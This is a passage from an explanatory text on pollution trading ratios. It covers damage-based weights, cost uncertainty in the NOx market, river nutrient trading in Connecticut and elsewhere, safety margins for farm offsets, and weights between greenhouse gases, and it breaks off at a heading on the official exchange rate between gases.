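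The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* in 2014, after a lower court had struck it down, and compliance began in 2015. Later legal disputes have been over how much states must cut. In 2023 the EPA issued the Good Neighbor Plan, which set stricter limits on summer nitrogen oxides. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in June 2024 while challenges continued, and in March 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider it. Neither step reversed the 2008 holding that region-wide trading needs some assurance for each state. The Acid Rain Program also remains law and still allows one-to-one trading nationwide, but because later rules are stricter, it now has little influence on emissions from eastern plants.

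### What a limit secures, and what it costs in lost trades

A zone limit caps emissions in a named place, or at least makes exceeding the cap expensive. Residents therefore know roughly how much pollution the market can bring them, whatever happens to fuel prices or abatement costs elsewhere. No trading ratio gives them that assurance, because even a ratio that exactly matched the harm would let emissions in a state rise without limit, as long as sources elsewhere gave up enough allowances.

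Zone limits also work better than trading ratios when information is poor. RECLAIM's designers only had to know the usual wind direction to set its limits. For a damage-based ratio, they would have needed to estimate how much more harm a coastal ton did than an inland one, and to defend that estimate against every refinery that would benefit from a lower one.

The drawback of this security is that some good trades never happen. In the two-plant example, a ban on selling from country to city would have blocked the harmful one-to-one trade. But the gain from the 5:1 ratio, which made the city plant the seller, would also have been lost, because a ban does not reward anyone for moving pollution from the city to the country.

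Allowance prices give a rough measure of the loss. If coastal allowances sell for $8,000 and inland ones for $3,000, letting one more ton move to the coast would save $5,000 in abatement costs. Blocking that trade is worthwhile only if the ton would do at least $5,000 more harm on the coast than inland. A regulator can therefore estimate the limit's marginal cost from the price gap, but still needs an estimate of damages to judge whether the limit is worthwhile.

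Illinois has a single assurance level, although the fine-particle estimates for Chicago and Kankakee County differ more than fourfold. One-to-one trading within the state does not account for any such difference. Smaller zones would account for more of it, but they would also make markets thinner.

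## Nitrogen oxides from power plants: when ratios based on damage did worse

Damage-based ratios could reflect the difference between Chicago and Kankakee without splitting a market into smaller zones. The best evidence on whether they would have helped a real market comes from the NOx Budget Program, the eastern market for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which used one-to-one trading. The economists Meredith Fowlie and Nicholas Muller eventually concluded that damage-based ratios would have left society worse off than one-to-one trading did.

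### A summer market

The Environmental Protection Agency designed the program to reduce ozone, which forms mostly in summer, so the cap applied only from May to September. The program ran from 2003 to 2008 and came to cover about 2,500 power-plant units and large industrial boilers. One allowance covered one ton anywhere in the region. The only trading ratio applied to allowances saved from earlier years, under the "flow control" provision that Holland and Yates point to. When owners had saved a great many allowances, they could use a certain share of their savings at one allowance per ton, but beyond that share they had to surrender two per ton.

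A plant's owner could adjust the boiler to form less NOx, a fairly cheap change, or install selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the gas but costs tens of millions of dollars at a large plant. Regulators had to set the cap before they knew what this equipment would cost at each site.

Deschenes and Weber estimate that, even without ratios, abatement under trading cost about one-sixth of what it would have cost under a non-market policy with the same total cuts. They also found a near-zero correlation between costs and damages, which suggests that trades did not generally move pollution towards people. Ratios could still have brought a further gain.

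### The gain when costs are known

Fowlie and Muller derive the size of that gain in *Appendices to: Market-based emissions regulation when damages vary across sources*. Their model has one plant with high marginal damage, d_H, and one with low marginal damage, d_L. Both damages are constant, and each plant's marginal abatement cost rises in a straight line as it cuts. If b_H and b_L are the slopes of those lines, and the regulator sets the best cap for each kind of trading, then

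gain from damage-based ratios = (d_H − d_L)² / [2 × (b_H + b_L)]

The city and rural plants from the earlier example have damages of $50 and $10 per unit and slopes of 2 and 1, so the gain from using the ratio is 1,600/6, or $267. Total emissions are 165 units under either rule, but the ratio moves some of them from the city to the country, which raises abatement costs by $267 and reduces damage by $533. The gain grows with the square of the damage gap and shrinks when marginal abatement costs rise steeply, as in the sulfur dioxide estimates.

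Moderate errors in the damage estimates do not eliminate the gain. Suppose the regulator estimates a damage gap of g and the true gap is g′. For taxes set at the estimated damages, Fowlie and Muller's algebra reduces to

gain = g × (2g′ − g) / [2 × (b_H + b_L)]

This is positive whenever the true gap is more than half the estimated one. Allowances lead to the same emissions as taxes when costs are known. A regulator who believes a city ton does $40 more harm than a rural ton can therefore use the 5:1 ratio safely if the real difference is at least $20. Mistakes about abatement costs are more troublesome.

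### An estimate that changed sign

In a draft from December 2010, Fowlie and Muller estimated that damage-based trading would have raised the NOx program's net benefits by 17 per cent, or almost $50 million a year. In their 2013 paper, *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, they found instead that it would have reduced welfare. They attribute the loss to abatement costs, which appear to have been higher than expected.

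The journal version, *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources* (Fowlie and Muller, 2019), reports a result in the same direction but more cautiously: one-to-one trading "can dominate" when costs exceed expectations. Both versions favour damage-based taxes over damage-based allowances.

The analysis covers 632 generating units. Fowlie and Muller combined data on the plants' abatement with damage estimates from AP2, a computer model like Muller and Mendelsohn's. They compared one-to-one trading with damage-based trading.

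Fowlie and Muller tested the assumption that damage per ton is constant at each plant by reducing all the units' emissions in steps to zero and recalculating marginal damage at 565 of them. The average rose from $1,705 to $1,840 a ton, or 8 per cent. At Mount Storm in West Virginia, where damage was most sensitive to the level of emissions, it rose from $1,000 to $1,170. The assumption therefore looks reasonable for most plants, though an average can hide the negative damages in some cities.

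The same two economists studied the same market and found first a gain and then a loss, which suggests that the effect was small compared with the uncertainty about costs. The loss also reflects the costs that owners actually faced. Damage-based ratios might have been the better choice given the information regulators had beforehand, even though they did worse.

### How a cost surprise reverses the ranking

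Holland and Yates built a small example to reproduce the finding. Plant A does $10 of damage per unit and plant B does $12. A's marginal abatement cost is 20 − e_A, where e_A is its emissions. B's is either 15 − e_B or 25 − e_B, with equal probability. Each owner knows its costs when it decides how much to emit, but the regulator has to set the cap and the weights before knowing which cost B has.

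The loss in the table, which economists call deadweight loss, is the amount by which abatement cost plus damage exceeds the lowest total possible with hindsight. The two rows for taxes follow from the same cost and damage figures.

| Rule | Emissions of A and B when B's costs are low | Emissions of A and B when B's costs are high | Damage, low and high | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one trading | 11.5 and 6.5 | 6.5 and 11.5 | $193 and $203 | $7.25 |
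| Damage-based ratio of 1.2 | 12.5 and 6.0 | 7.5 and 10.1 | $196 and $196 | $7.38 |
| Same tax of $11 on both | 9 and 4 | 9 and 14 | $138 and $258 | $1.00 |
| Taxes of $10 and $12 | 10 and 3 | 10 and 13 | $136 and $256 | $0 |

When B's costs are high, the best outcome is for A to emit 10 units and B to emit 13, which does $256 of damage. Both markets keep emissions far below this because the regulator set their caps based on B's average costs. They differ in how much relief they give B.

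Under the damage-based ratio, A must give up 1.2 units for each extra unit B emits, so trade leaves total damage at $196. B ends up with a marginal abatement cost of $14.95, although its last unit of emissions does $12 of damage. A's marginal abatement cost is $12.46, and its last unit does $10 of damage. With these cost curves, the loss at each plant is half the square of the difference between marginal abatement cost and marginal damage, which is $4.35 for B and $3.03 for A.

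Under one-to-one trading, B can emit one more unit for each unit A gives up. Damage rises to $203, which is an improvement here because the ideal is $256. Both marginal abatement costs are now $13.50, which is further from A's damage and closer to B's, so A's loss rises to $6.13 while B's falls to $1.13. The total loss is slightly lower than under the damage-based ratio. When B's costs are low, one-to-one trading instead lets damage fall to $193, and the ideal is lower still.

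One-to-one trading therefore has an accidental advantage, because it lets total damage rise when cuts at the more harmful plant are expensive and fall when they are cheap. A damage-based ratio is designed to prevent this by holding total damage fixed.

One-to-one trading does better only if its advantage under cost surprises exceeds the loss from its usual misallocation. If the surprise moves B's marginal abatement cost up or down by s dollars, one-to-one trading loses 1 + 0.25s² dollars and the damage-based ratio loses 0.295s² dollars. The ratio does better until s reaches about $4.70. In the example s is $5, so one-to-one trading does better by 13 cents.

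The result also depends on which plant's costs are uncertain. If A's costs were uncertain by $5 instead of B's, the damage-based ratio would lose $5.12 and one-to-one trading $7.25. If both plants' costs rose by $5 together, the losses would be $24.80 and $26. So in this model damage-based ratios do worse only if the extra cost falls mainly on plants whose emissions do more harm; a general rise in costs is not enough. The real program had hundreds of plants and a cap that was not chosen by this method, so the example does not refute Fowlie and Muller's explanation, but it suggests that where the unexpected costs fell mattered as much as how high they were.

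### Why taxes handled the surprise better

With taxes of $10 and $12, each owner cuts emissions until cutting another unit would cost more than the harm that unit does. B emits 13 units when its costs are high and 3 when they are low, which is the right amount in each case. The regulator doesn't need to know B's costs, because no cap limits how B responds to them.

Even a single tax of $11 on both plants loses $1, far less than either market does. In this example, switching from allowances to taxes saves more than $6, while changing the weights saves at most about 30 cents.

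Fowlie and Muller's appendices also cover the case where the regulator misjudges the slopes of the cost curves. If costs rise more steeply than expected, the gain from replacing a single tax with damage-based taxes shrinks but never becomes negative.

Taxes work well here because marginal damage is constant. If the harm from each extra ton rises quickly as emissions grow, letting emissions vary with costs can cause large losses. In another example, Holland and Yates keep the same cost curves but set marginal damage equal to 5 plus total emissions, regardless of where they occur. One-to-one trading with a cap of 10 then loses $2.08 on average. The best single tax, $15, would let emissions range from 5 to 15 units and lose $8.33.

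This is an instance of a general result that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1974, that taxes tend to do better than caps when marginal damage is flatter than marginal abatement cost, and worse when it is steeper. Fowlie and Muller found that the marginal damage from nitrogen oxides was nearly flat, which favours taxes.

If marginal damage varies, the best tax for a plant may differ from the plant's expected marginal damage. Holland and Yates show that the tax should be higher than expected marginal damage if damage tends to be high when the plant would respond strongly to the tax, and lower if damage tends to be high when the plant would respond weakly.

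### Weights that allow for surprises

Taxes are not always politically or legally possible, so Holland and Yates looked for the best weights in an allowance market. The regulator sets weights r₁ and r₂ and a fixed cap to minimise the average of abatement cost plus damage over all possible costs. The owners then learn their costs, trade at an allowance price p, and choose emissions e₁ and e₂. As before, each cuts until its marginal abatement cost equals p times its weight, and the allowances they surrender add up to the cap:

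r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ = cap

Total emissions are fixed when all weights are equal, but otherwise they depend on who ends up with the allowances. If a source with a weight of 1.1 sells 11 allowances to one with a weight of 0.9, the seller must emit 10 units less and the buyer can emit 12.2 units more. The weights therefore determine how total emissions respond to unexpected costs, as well as which source makes the cuts.

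We can find the best weights by starting from the damage-based ones and considering a small increase in r₁. Source 1 then needs more allowances for its existing emissions, equal to e₁ times the increase. Since the cap is fixed, the two sources together have to free that many allowances by cutting emissions.

Freeing one allowance costs p in abatement. It also avoids some damage, m, which is the same at either source because m = d₁/r₁ = d₂/r₂. Averaged over the possible costs, the increase in r₁ therefore changes total cost at the rate

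average of (p − m) × e₁

The regulator has already chosen the cap so that the average allowance price equals m. If the average price were higher, issuing more allowances would save more in abatement than it added in damage. Replacing m with the average price gives

average of (p × e₁) − (average p) × (average e₁) = Cov(p, e₁)

Cov(p, e₁), the covariance between the allowance price and source 1's emissions, is positive if the source tends to emit more when the price is high. If the covariance is positive, raising r₁ would increase total cost, so the regulator should lower it. Damage-based weights can be best only if the covariance is zero for every source. The derivation applies only to the regular case, where damage-based trading keeps m constant.

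With two sources, the covariances have opposite signs unless both are zero, because r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ is fixed. In the example with plants A and B, the allowance price under the damage-based weights is $8.21 when B's costs are low and $13.57 when they are high. B's emissions rise with the price and A's emissions fall, so the regulator should lower B's weight and raise A's. The best weights are 1.04 for B and 0.96 for A, which give a trading ratio of 1.08 instead of 1.2 and an average loss of $7.06.

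Here the correction moves the ratio towards one because the more harmful plant also has the less predictable costs. If A's costs were the uncertain ones, the best ratio would be above 1.2. When marginal abatement costs are straight lines and surprises are independent, the correction depends on the variance of each source's costs divided by the slope of its cost line. Sources with an unusually high figure should get favourable weights, and damage-based weights are best only when the figure is the same for all sources.

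Unequal weights can thus be best even when every ton does equal harm. In the example where marginal damage depends on total emissions, the best weights are 1.03 for the plant with known costs and 0.98 for the plant with uncertain ones. With these weights, total emissions rise from 9.87 units when costs are low to 10.14 when they are high. With perfect information, the regulator would choose 8.34 and 11.67. The weights reduce the average loss only from $2.08 to $1.92, because a fixed supply of allowances leaves little room for total emissions to vary.

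### A global carbon market and a river system

Holland and Yates applied the method to a hypothetical carbon market covering industry in China, Europe, South and South-East Asia, and the United States. A ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, so the damage-based weights all equal one. The cap cuts emissions to about half the level expected without controls. The uncertainty is in that uncontrolled level. In the cases below, each uncertain region's level has an even chance of being above or below expectations by the percentage given.

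| What is uncertain | Best weight for China | Best weights elsewhere | Yearly loss with equal weights | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions, by 50% | 0.88 | 1.06–1.13 | $15.7 billion | 4.5% |
| All regions, by 10% | 0.995 | 1.003–1.005 | $0.61 billion | 0.16% |
| China only, by 50% | 0.80 | 1.15 | $9.6 billion | 21.7% |
| China only, by 10% | 0.99 | 1.01 | $0.38 billion | 0.9% |

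China gets a favourable weight because it emits the most, so surprises there have the most effect on the world price. The benefit averages about $2 billion a year when uncertainty is 50 per cent for China alone, and is almost nothing when uncertainty is small. When uncertainty is 50 per cent for all four regions, the best weights do better than equal weights in about three-quarters of possible outcomes, by an average of $1.40 billion, and worse in the rest, by an average of $1.38 billion.

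These weights would be hard to defend in a negotiation. In the third case, one ton given up by an American factory would let a Chinese factory emit 1.44 tons, although a ton does the same harm from either factory. China would get this ratio because the regulator knows less about its future emissions, so every government would have an incentive to make its own emissions look unpredictable.

Holland and Yates's 2014 working paper reports the second application, a market for nitrogen from 51 wastewater treatment plants in North Carolina and Virginia. The plants discharge into rivers that flow to a coastal estuary, and the model measures damage at 96 sites. Each plant's expected costs depend on its size, and uncertainty grows in proportion.

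Compared with damage-based weights, the best weights reduce the loss by 19 to 75 per cent, depending on how uncertain costs are and how quickly damage rises. In the most favourable case, the best weights range from 0.015 to 6.55, while the damage-based weights range from 0.063 to 3.55. Most of the benefit comes from a few very large plants. The improvement falls from 75 to 28 per cent if the plant with the highest expected costs is given average costs and uncertainty, and to less than 1 per cent if all 51 plants are made alike.

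The percentages make the benefit look larger than it is. In the most favourable case, the loss falls from $97,000 to $24,000 a year, which saves $73,000 in a system where abatement and damage cost $9.87 million. Running the more complicated scheme could easily cost more than this saving. The best weights may also be illegal. The Clean Water Act, the main American law on water pollution, allows treatment plants upstream of an estuary to trade only if water quality there stays constant. Damage-based weights can meet this condition, but weights that let pollution rise when costs are high may not.

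### When a regulator can rely on damage-based ratios

The model with plants A and B also gives a test for choosing between damage-based ratios and one-to-one trading. Suppose both plants' cost lines have the same slope, their cost surprises are independent, and the regulator sets the best cap for each rule using expected costs. If v_H and v_L are the variances of marginal abatement cost at the more and less harmful plants, damage-based ratios have the lower average loss when

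v_H − v_L < (d_H − d_L) × (d_H² + d_L²) / (d_H + d_L)

If costs at the more harmful plant are at least as predictable as at the other, the left side is zero or negative and the ratios always do better. Otherwise, which does better depends mostly on the gap between the two plants' damages. With damages of $12 and $10, the right side is 22.2, so a typical surprise of $4.70 in costs at the more harmful plant is enough to make one-to-one trading better. With damages of $50 and $10, the surprise would have to be about $42, nearly as large as the damage from that plant.

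To apply the test, a regulator needs to know how much marginal damages differ, whether they stay roughly constant as emissions change, and whether the most harmful sources also have the least predictable costs. Air-quality models can help with the first two. The third is harder to determine because owners know more about their costs than the regulator does and may gain from hiding them.

Holland and Yates suggest estimating cost uncertainty from past abatement or from something easy to observe, such as a plant's size. In an existing market, the regulator could measure directly whether each source's emissions rise or fall with the allowance price. They propose doing this for the European carbon market, which had then operated under one-to-one trading for about seven years. But all these methods rely on past costs, and the NOx program ran into trouble because costs differed from expectations.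 If harm differs fivefold between plants, a regulator can use damage-based ratios without knowing much about costs. If it differs by only 20 per cent, even modest cost surprises at the more harmful plants could cancel the gain.

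## River nutrients: ratios for distance and for uncertainty

Connecticut's sewage plants discharge nitrogen into rivers and coastal waters that lead to Long Island Sound, the inlet between Connecticut and New York's Long Island. A pound of nitrogen from one plant can do up to about six times as much harm as a pound from another. Since 2002 the state has run a market in which the charge for an excess pound depends on where the plant is.

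The Nitrogen Credit Advisory Board, which proposes the market's prices, explains that nitrogen does its damage by feeding algae. When the algae die and sink, the bacteria that decompose them use up oxygen. In late summer a layer of warm surface water keeps fresh oxygen from mixing down, so animals near the bottom cannot feed, grow or breed normally. The damage is worst in the western half of the Sound.

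### What a river removes on the way

Not all the nitrogen a plant discharges reaches the sea. Bacteria in the riverbed turn some of it into nitrogen gas, and aquatic plants and algae take up more. Phosphorus, the other main nutrient in these markets, also sticks to silt and settles behind dams.

Suppose a river removes a tenth of its nitrogen each day. If water from a plant takes three days to reach the sea, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of the plant's nitrogen arrives, so the plant's delivery coefficient is 0.73. A regulator can estimate a coefficient for each stretch of river and multiply them to get the coefficient for the whole route.

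If only the load at the river mouth matters, the delivery coefficients can serve as weights. When the upstream plant buys from a plant at the mouth, the trading ratio is 0.73, because the seller gives up only 0.73 pounds for each extra pound the upstream plant discharges. When the plant at the mouth buys, the ratio is 1/0.73, or 1.37.

### A trade on the Housatonic

Connecticut's weights also reflect what happens after the nitrogen reaches the Sound. State law, as reproduced by FindLaw, calls the weight an equivalency factor. It is the change in the Sound's dissolved oxygen per unit of a plant's nitrogen, divided by the change per unit from the area with the greatest effect. Plants on the western shore have a factor of 1.00, while Jewett City, in the east, has 0.17. Multiplying pounds of nitrogen by the factor gives "equalized" pounds, the unit of trade.

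The Board's figures for 2019 include two plants in the basin of the Housatonic River, Danbury upstream and Derby near the coast:

| Plant | Factor | Limit (lb a day) | Discharge (lb a day) | Equalized pounds a day | Payment for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danbury | 0.46 | 442 | 355 | 40.02 sold | $94,268 received |
| Derby | 0.67 | 71 | 78 | 4.69 bought | $9,946 paid |
| Norwalk | 1.00 | 718 | 567 | 151.00 sold | $355,683 received |
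| Hartford | 0.20 | 2,377 | 4,218 | 368.20 bought | $780,823 paid |

Derby exceeded its limit by 7 pounds a day, so it needed 7 × 0.67, or 4.69, equalized pounds. To supply them, Danbury had to stay 4.69/0.46, or 10.2, pounds below its own limit. The trading ratio is 0.67/0.46, or 1.46. Nitrogen from both plants enters the Sound at the same river mouth, so the difference between their factors should mainly reflect losses in the river. If so, about 31 per cent of the nitrogen from Danbury disappears before it reaches Derby.

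The ratio between Norwalk, on the western shore, and Hartford, on the Connecticut River, is 0.2, so Norwalk's 151 spare pounds could cover 755 of Hartford's 1,841 excess pounds. The state's plants together discharged 16 per cent more nitrogen than their limits allowed that year, largely because of Hartford, but only 2 per cent more in equalized pounds.

Plants trade through the state, which collects money from those above their limits and shares it among those below. The Board calculates the price per equalized pound by dividing the yearly cost of nitrogen removal by the equalized pounds removed, which gave $5.81 in 2019. This price does not respond to demand, so supply and demand need not match. In 2019 buyers paid for 1,857 equalized pounds a day but sellers had only 1,672, so some of the money did not pay for any reduction. In 2020 sellers had 2,570 and buyers needed 711, and sellers'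 income per equalized pound fell from $6.45 to $1.36. This left plants little reward for discharging less than their limits allowed.

According to the Connecticut Department of Energy and Environmental Protection's *Nitrogen Control Program for Long Island Sound*, the state had nevertheless cut its nitrogen load by nearly 65 per cent by 2014, and the load was below the combined limit in seven of the nine years to 2023. The Board estimates that the state saved hundreds of millions of dollars by not upgrading every plant to the highest standard. An early account of the exchange published by the Convention on Biological Diversity reports that upgrades clustered in the west, where they earned more equalized pounds. This is weaker evidence that the incentive worked than the account claims, because the upgrades it counts began in 1993, nine years before trading, and the state helped to pay for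 them through grants and cheap loans.

### Protecting every point on a river

Connecticut's factors are designed to protect the Sound, but they do not by themselves stop nitrogen from building up in the river below Hartford. Hung and Shaw's *A trading-ratio system for trading water pollution discharge permits* (2005) proposed a way to protect every stretch of a river without the many separate markets that Montgomery's pollution licences require.

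The regulator divides the river into zones and works from the source to the mouth. In each zone it starts from the largest load that the water can carry, subtracts what will arrive from upstream if every zone there uses its full cap, and issues allowances for the rest. Suppose 80 per cent of the nutrients in zone 1 reach zone 2, and half of those in zone 2 reach zone 3:

| Units a day | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
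|---|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted load | 100 | 120 | 90 |
| Load arriving from upstream | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Cap on the zone's own discharges | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Load after zone 1 sells 10 allowances to zone 3 | 90 | 112 | 90 |

Plants may sell allowances only to plants downstream, and the delivery coefficient determines how much more the buyer may discharge. The coefficient from zone 1 to zone 3 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so 10 allowances from zone 1 let a plant in zone 3 discharge 4 more units. Hung and Shaw call 0.4 the trading ratio because they count units gained for each unit given up. The ratio is usually stated as units given up for each unit gained, which is 2.5 here.

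The last row of the table shows why such a trade cannot breach a limit. The seller discharges less, so the water is cleaner from there down to the buyer. The buyer's extra discharge exactly replaces what would have arrived from the seller, so the load from the buyer's zone to the sea is unchanged. A sale from a downstream zone to an upstream one could breach a limit. If zone 2 gave up 8 units so that zone 1 could discharge 10 more, the load in zone 2 would stay at 120, but the load in zone 1 would rise to 110, above its limit.

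In the general form that Zhao, Poe and Boisvert (2015), in *Management Areas and Fixed Costs in the Economics of Water Quality Trading*, set out, each plant must satisfy

discharge ≤ its zone's cap + Σ (delivery coefficient × allowances bought upstream) − allowances sold downstream

As with Montgomery's licences, trade leads to the least-cost outcome without the regulator knowing any plant's costs. Here, though, that outcome is the least costly only among those allowed by the ban on upstream purchases.

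A very strict limit downstream can force the regulator to cut caps upstream. If zone 3 could carry only 50 units, the 60 arriving from upstream would already exceed its limit. The regulator would have to issue no allowances in zone 3 and cut the caps in zone 1 or zone 2 to lower the load in zone 2 to 100.

Konishi, Coggins and Wang (2015) found that the scheme works even when damage rises unevenly with pollution, but can fail at hot spots where two branches of a river meet. Plants on different branches cannot trade with each other, because neither plant's discharge reaches the other. If the junction is the point most at risk, the regulator has to divide the pollution allowed there between the branches in advance, without knowing which branch's plants could make cuts more cheaply.

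Protecting every point may also cost more than it is worth. Zhao and colleagues modelled 22 sewage works in New Jersey's Passaic River basin that had to cut their phosphorus concentrations by more than 80 per cent. Trading under Hung and Shaw's rules cut costs by less than 1 per cent. Yet water modelling had shown that only two places in the basin needed the strict limit.

Zhao and colleagues therefore tried three larger "management areas", each defined by the point at its downstream end. Plants within an area could trade in either direction, at ratios based on how much of each plant's phosphorus reached that point. Savings rose to over 13 per cent. That figure also includes the fixed cost of equipment, which some plants could avoid by buying allowances, so the wider areas account for only part of the increase. Trades could also make some stretches dirtier, though simulations suggested that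 the river would still meet its limits at the points that mattered.

Farrow, Schultz and colleagues (2005) instead add up the damage each source does along the whole stretch it affects and set trading ratios from the totals. They applied this to sewer overflows in the upper Ohio River basin and found large savings with no increase in total damage, although the amount discharged rose.

### Why a farm pound counts for less

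A sewage works can measure the nutrients leaving its pipe. Nutrients from a farm wash off fields in the rain and seep through the soil, so nobody can meter them in the same way. If a farmer plants a strip of grass beside a stream, an agency has to use a model to estimate how many pounds of nutrients the strip keeps out of the water. The model may overestimate this amount, a storm may overwhelm the strip, or the farmer may plough it up.

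When a factory buys this reduction, an estimated decrease offsets a measured increase. Many regulators therefore add a safety margin. Woodward (2001), in *The environmentally optimal trading ratio*, lists American schemes as they stood in 1999. The Kalamazoo River project in Michigan and the Dillon Reservoir scheme in Colorado used a ratio of two. The Tar-Pamlico scheme in North Carolina used three for changes on cropland and two for livestock operations.

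A margin of two protects well against a model that overestimates reductions. If farm measures achieve half of what the model predicts, two estimated pounds supply one real pound, and the river is no worse off. If they achieve all of it, the river is cleaner than before. A margin protects much less well against outright failure, because a failed measure supplies no reduction, however many pounds the buyer purchased from it. A buyer would do better to manage that risk by spreading its purchases over several farms or checking that the measures are still in place.

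Unpredictable weather is a weaker reason for a margin than it seems. Woodward notes an objection by the economist Richard Horan, that economic theory does not support high ratios just because farm pollution is riskier. Suppose a farm loses 10 pounds of nitrogen in a dry year and 30 in a wet one, and a grass strip stops a quarter of it, an average of 5 pounds. If a factory discharges 5 more pounds every year in exchange, the combined load rises by 2.5 pounds in dry years and falls by 2.5 in wet ones. A farm pound could therefore deserve to count for more than a factory pound if the strip works in heavy rain, when the river carries the most pollution, and for less if the strip fails then.

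Some regulators also want each trade to make the water cleaner, so they cancel, or "retire", part of what the buyer obtains. The 120 per cent rule for new factories in the 1970s did the same for air pollution. In 1999 Michigan proposed rules that required trading ratios both to allow for uncertainty and to provide a net benefit to water quality.

### What happens when the multipliers stack

Regulators can multiply all these adjustments together:

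total ratio = (buyer's delivery coefficient / seller's) × safety margin / (1 − share retired)

If 80 per cent of a factory's nitrogen reaches an estuary and 50 per cent of a farm's does, the delivery ratio is 1.6. A safety margin of two raises the trading ratio to 3.2, and retiring a tenth of the purchase raises it to 3.56. If the farmer can cut a pound for $10, the factory has to pay about $36 for each extra pound it discharges. The factory would instead install its own equipment at $30 a pound, although buying from the farmer would have cost only $16 with the delivery ratio alone.

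An extra multiplier of two leaves a gap between the two parties' costs, because trade stops when the seller can still supply the next unit of improvement for half the buyer's cost.

Woodward's model illustrates how much trade this prevents. It assumes that every unit of pollution does the same harm and that there is no uncertainty, so the damage-based ratio is one. Buyers would pay $10 to avoid their first unit of abatement and a dollar less for each further unit. Sellers' marginal cost starts at zero and rises by 50 cents a unit.

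| Trading ratio | Extra units buyers discharge | Units sellers cut | Net fall in pollution | Saving in abatement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 | $33.33 |
| 1.25 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 | $28.07 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | $16.67 |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 3.6 | $12.12 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 3.3 | $5.56 |

A trading ratio of 2 cuts both the units buyers gain and the saving from trade in half. But it also reduces pollution, because sellers cut twice as much as buyers add. Beyond a certain point, a higher ratio prevents so many trades that the net fall in pollution shrinks. Woodward calls the ratio that reduces pollution most "environmentally optimal", and here it is about 2.7.

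The optimal ratio depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. If a 1 per cent higher price increases the quantity supplied by s per cent and reduces the quantity demanded by η per cent, Woodward's result amounts to

environmentally optimal ratio = (1 + 1/s) / (1 − 1/η)

When s and η are both 3, the optimal ratio is (4/3)/(2/3), or 2. If η is 1 or less, there is no optimum, because buyers' demand responds so little to price that every increase in the ratio makes the water cleaner. An agency that simply wanted as much abatement as possible from each trade might therefore also choose a ratio of two or three, which regulators usually defend as protection against uncertainty.

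Woodward does not recommend this. In the model, a ratio of 2.5 raises total abatement by 36 per cent, but it costs 22 per cent more than achieving the same abatement with a tighter cap and one-to-one trading. A ratio of 1.25 raises abatement by about 15 per cent at an extra cost of less than 2 per cent. A tighter cap is always the cheaper way to get cleaner water, but a modest ratio costs only slightly more, and an agency may be able to impose one when it cannot get political agreement to a tighter cap.

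Markets can be thin for reasons other than large multipliers. Zhao and colleagues cite reviews which found that nearly all active American water-quality schemes had little trade and small savings at best. They point to the small number of plants on most rivers and to the cost of equipment, which rises in large steps. A plant owner is unlikely to build extra capacity in the hope that one of a few neighbours will buy the surplus. Lower ratios also do not help where plants have no need to buy. In 2021 the New England Interstate Water Pollution Control Commission considered whether to extend trading around Long Island Sound. Its *LISS Nutrient Trading Summary Report* concluded that most plants already discharged well below their limits and had no reason to buy.

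England combines several multipliers in a market for wildlife habitat. Since February 2024 most large developments have had to increase biodiversity by at least 10 per cent, measured in units under an official metric, and developers can buy units of habitat created elsewhere. Habitat in the same local planning area or natural landscape area as the loss counts in full. In a neighbouring area it counts for 0.75, and further away for 0.5, which makes the trading ratios 1, 1.33 and 2. Other multipliers reduce the value of habitats that are difficult to create or slow to mature. The distance multiplier encourages developers to replace nature near where they destroyed it. It is not a delivery coefficient, because a new meadow does not deliver anything to the site of the old one.

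### When the target is an average

If the share of nitrogen that reaches an estuary depends on the weather, no trading ratio can guarantee the actual load. Rabotyagov, Feng and Kling (2006), in *Optimal Design of Permit Markets with an Ex Ante Pollution Target*, argue that the only meaningful target is then an expected, or average, level. Rabotyagov and Feng point out that many Clean Water Act limits are in practice annual averages, despite the official name "total maximum daily load".

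With such a target, delivery coefficients are generally not the cheapest weights, even when the regulator knows them exactly. In the 2006 model, all of plant 1's discharge reaches the water that the regulator wants to protect, and a share d of plant 2's does. Plant 1's marginal abatement cost is the same for every unit it cuts, but the regulator knows only its average, a, and standard deviation, σ. Plant 2's marginal cost rises as it cuts. Plant 1 has a weight of one. If cost surprises at the two plants are unrelated, the best weight for plant 2 is

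best weight = d × a² / (a² − σ²)

This is higher than d whenever plant 1's costs are uncertain. With d equal to 0.5, an average cost of $10 and a standard deviation of $3, it is 0.55.

As with Holland and Yates's weights, the benefit comes from letting pollution vary with costs. When plant 1's costs are high, plant 2 makes further cuts to sell allowances. Each unit it cuts lowers the load by 0.5 units but frees 0.55 allowances for plant 1, so the load rises by a net 0.05 units. The regulator also has to set the cap above the pollution target to keep the average load at that target. If plant 2 is likely to discharge 100 units, this takes about 5 extra allowances.

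The higher weight also makes plant 2 cut more than its effect on the water justifies, which offsets part of the saving. In the example, if plant 2's marginal cost rises by $2 a unit, the net saving averages only 6 cents. If the standard deviation is $7 instead of $3, the best weight is 0.98 and the net saving averages $2.94. Delivery coefficients are therefore a good approximation unless costs are very hard to predict. If costs at the two plants tend to rise together, the best weight can be below the delivery coefficient.

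Weather can affect costs and delivery at the same time. According to Rabotyagov and colleagues, plant 2's weight should be higher still if plant 1's costs tend to be high when more of plant 2's pollution arrives. Heavy rain might produce this combination. It made nitrogen removal harder at Connecticut's sewage works in 2019, and it can wash nutrients downstream before a river can remove them. The cheapest scheme would then allow the most pollution in wet years, when the river already delivers the most. This makes sense if each extra pound always does the same harm, but not if a single bad summer can leave an estuary without oxygen.

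## Greenhouse gases: exchange rates between unlike gases

Unlike a river market, a greenhouse gas market can largely ignore where emissions occur, because carbon dioxide and methane stay in the air long enough to spread around the globe. But a market that covers both gases needs a weight for each, because they differ in how much heat they trap and how long they last. A ton of methane traps far more heat than a ton of carbon dioxide at first, but methane lasts only about 12 years on average, while much of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries. Carbon dioxide has a weight of one by convention, and methane's weight is usually its global warming potential (GWP).

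### How the official rate works

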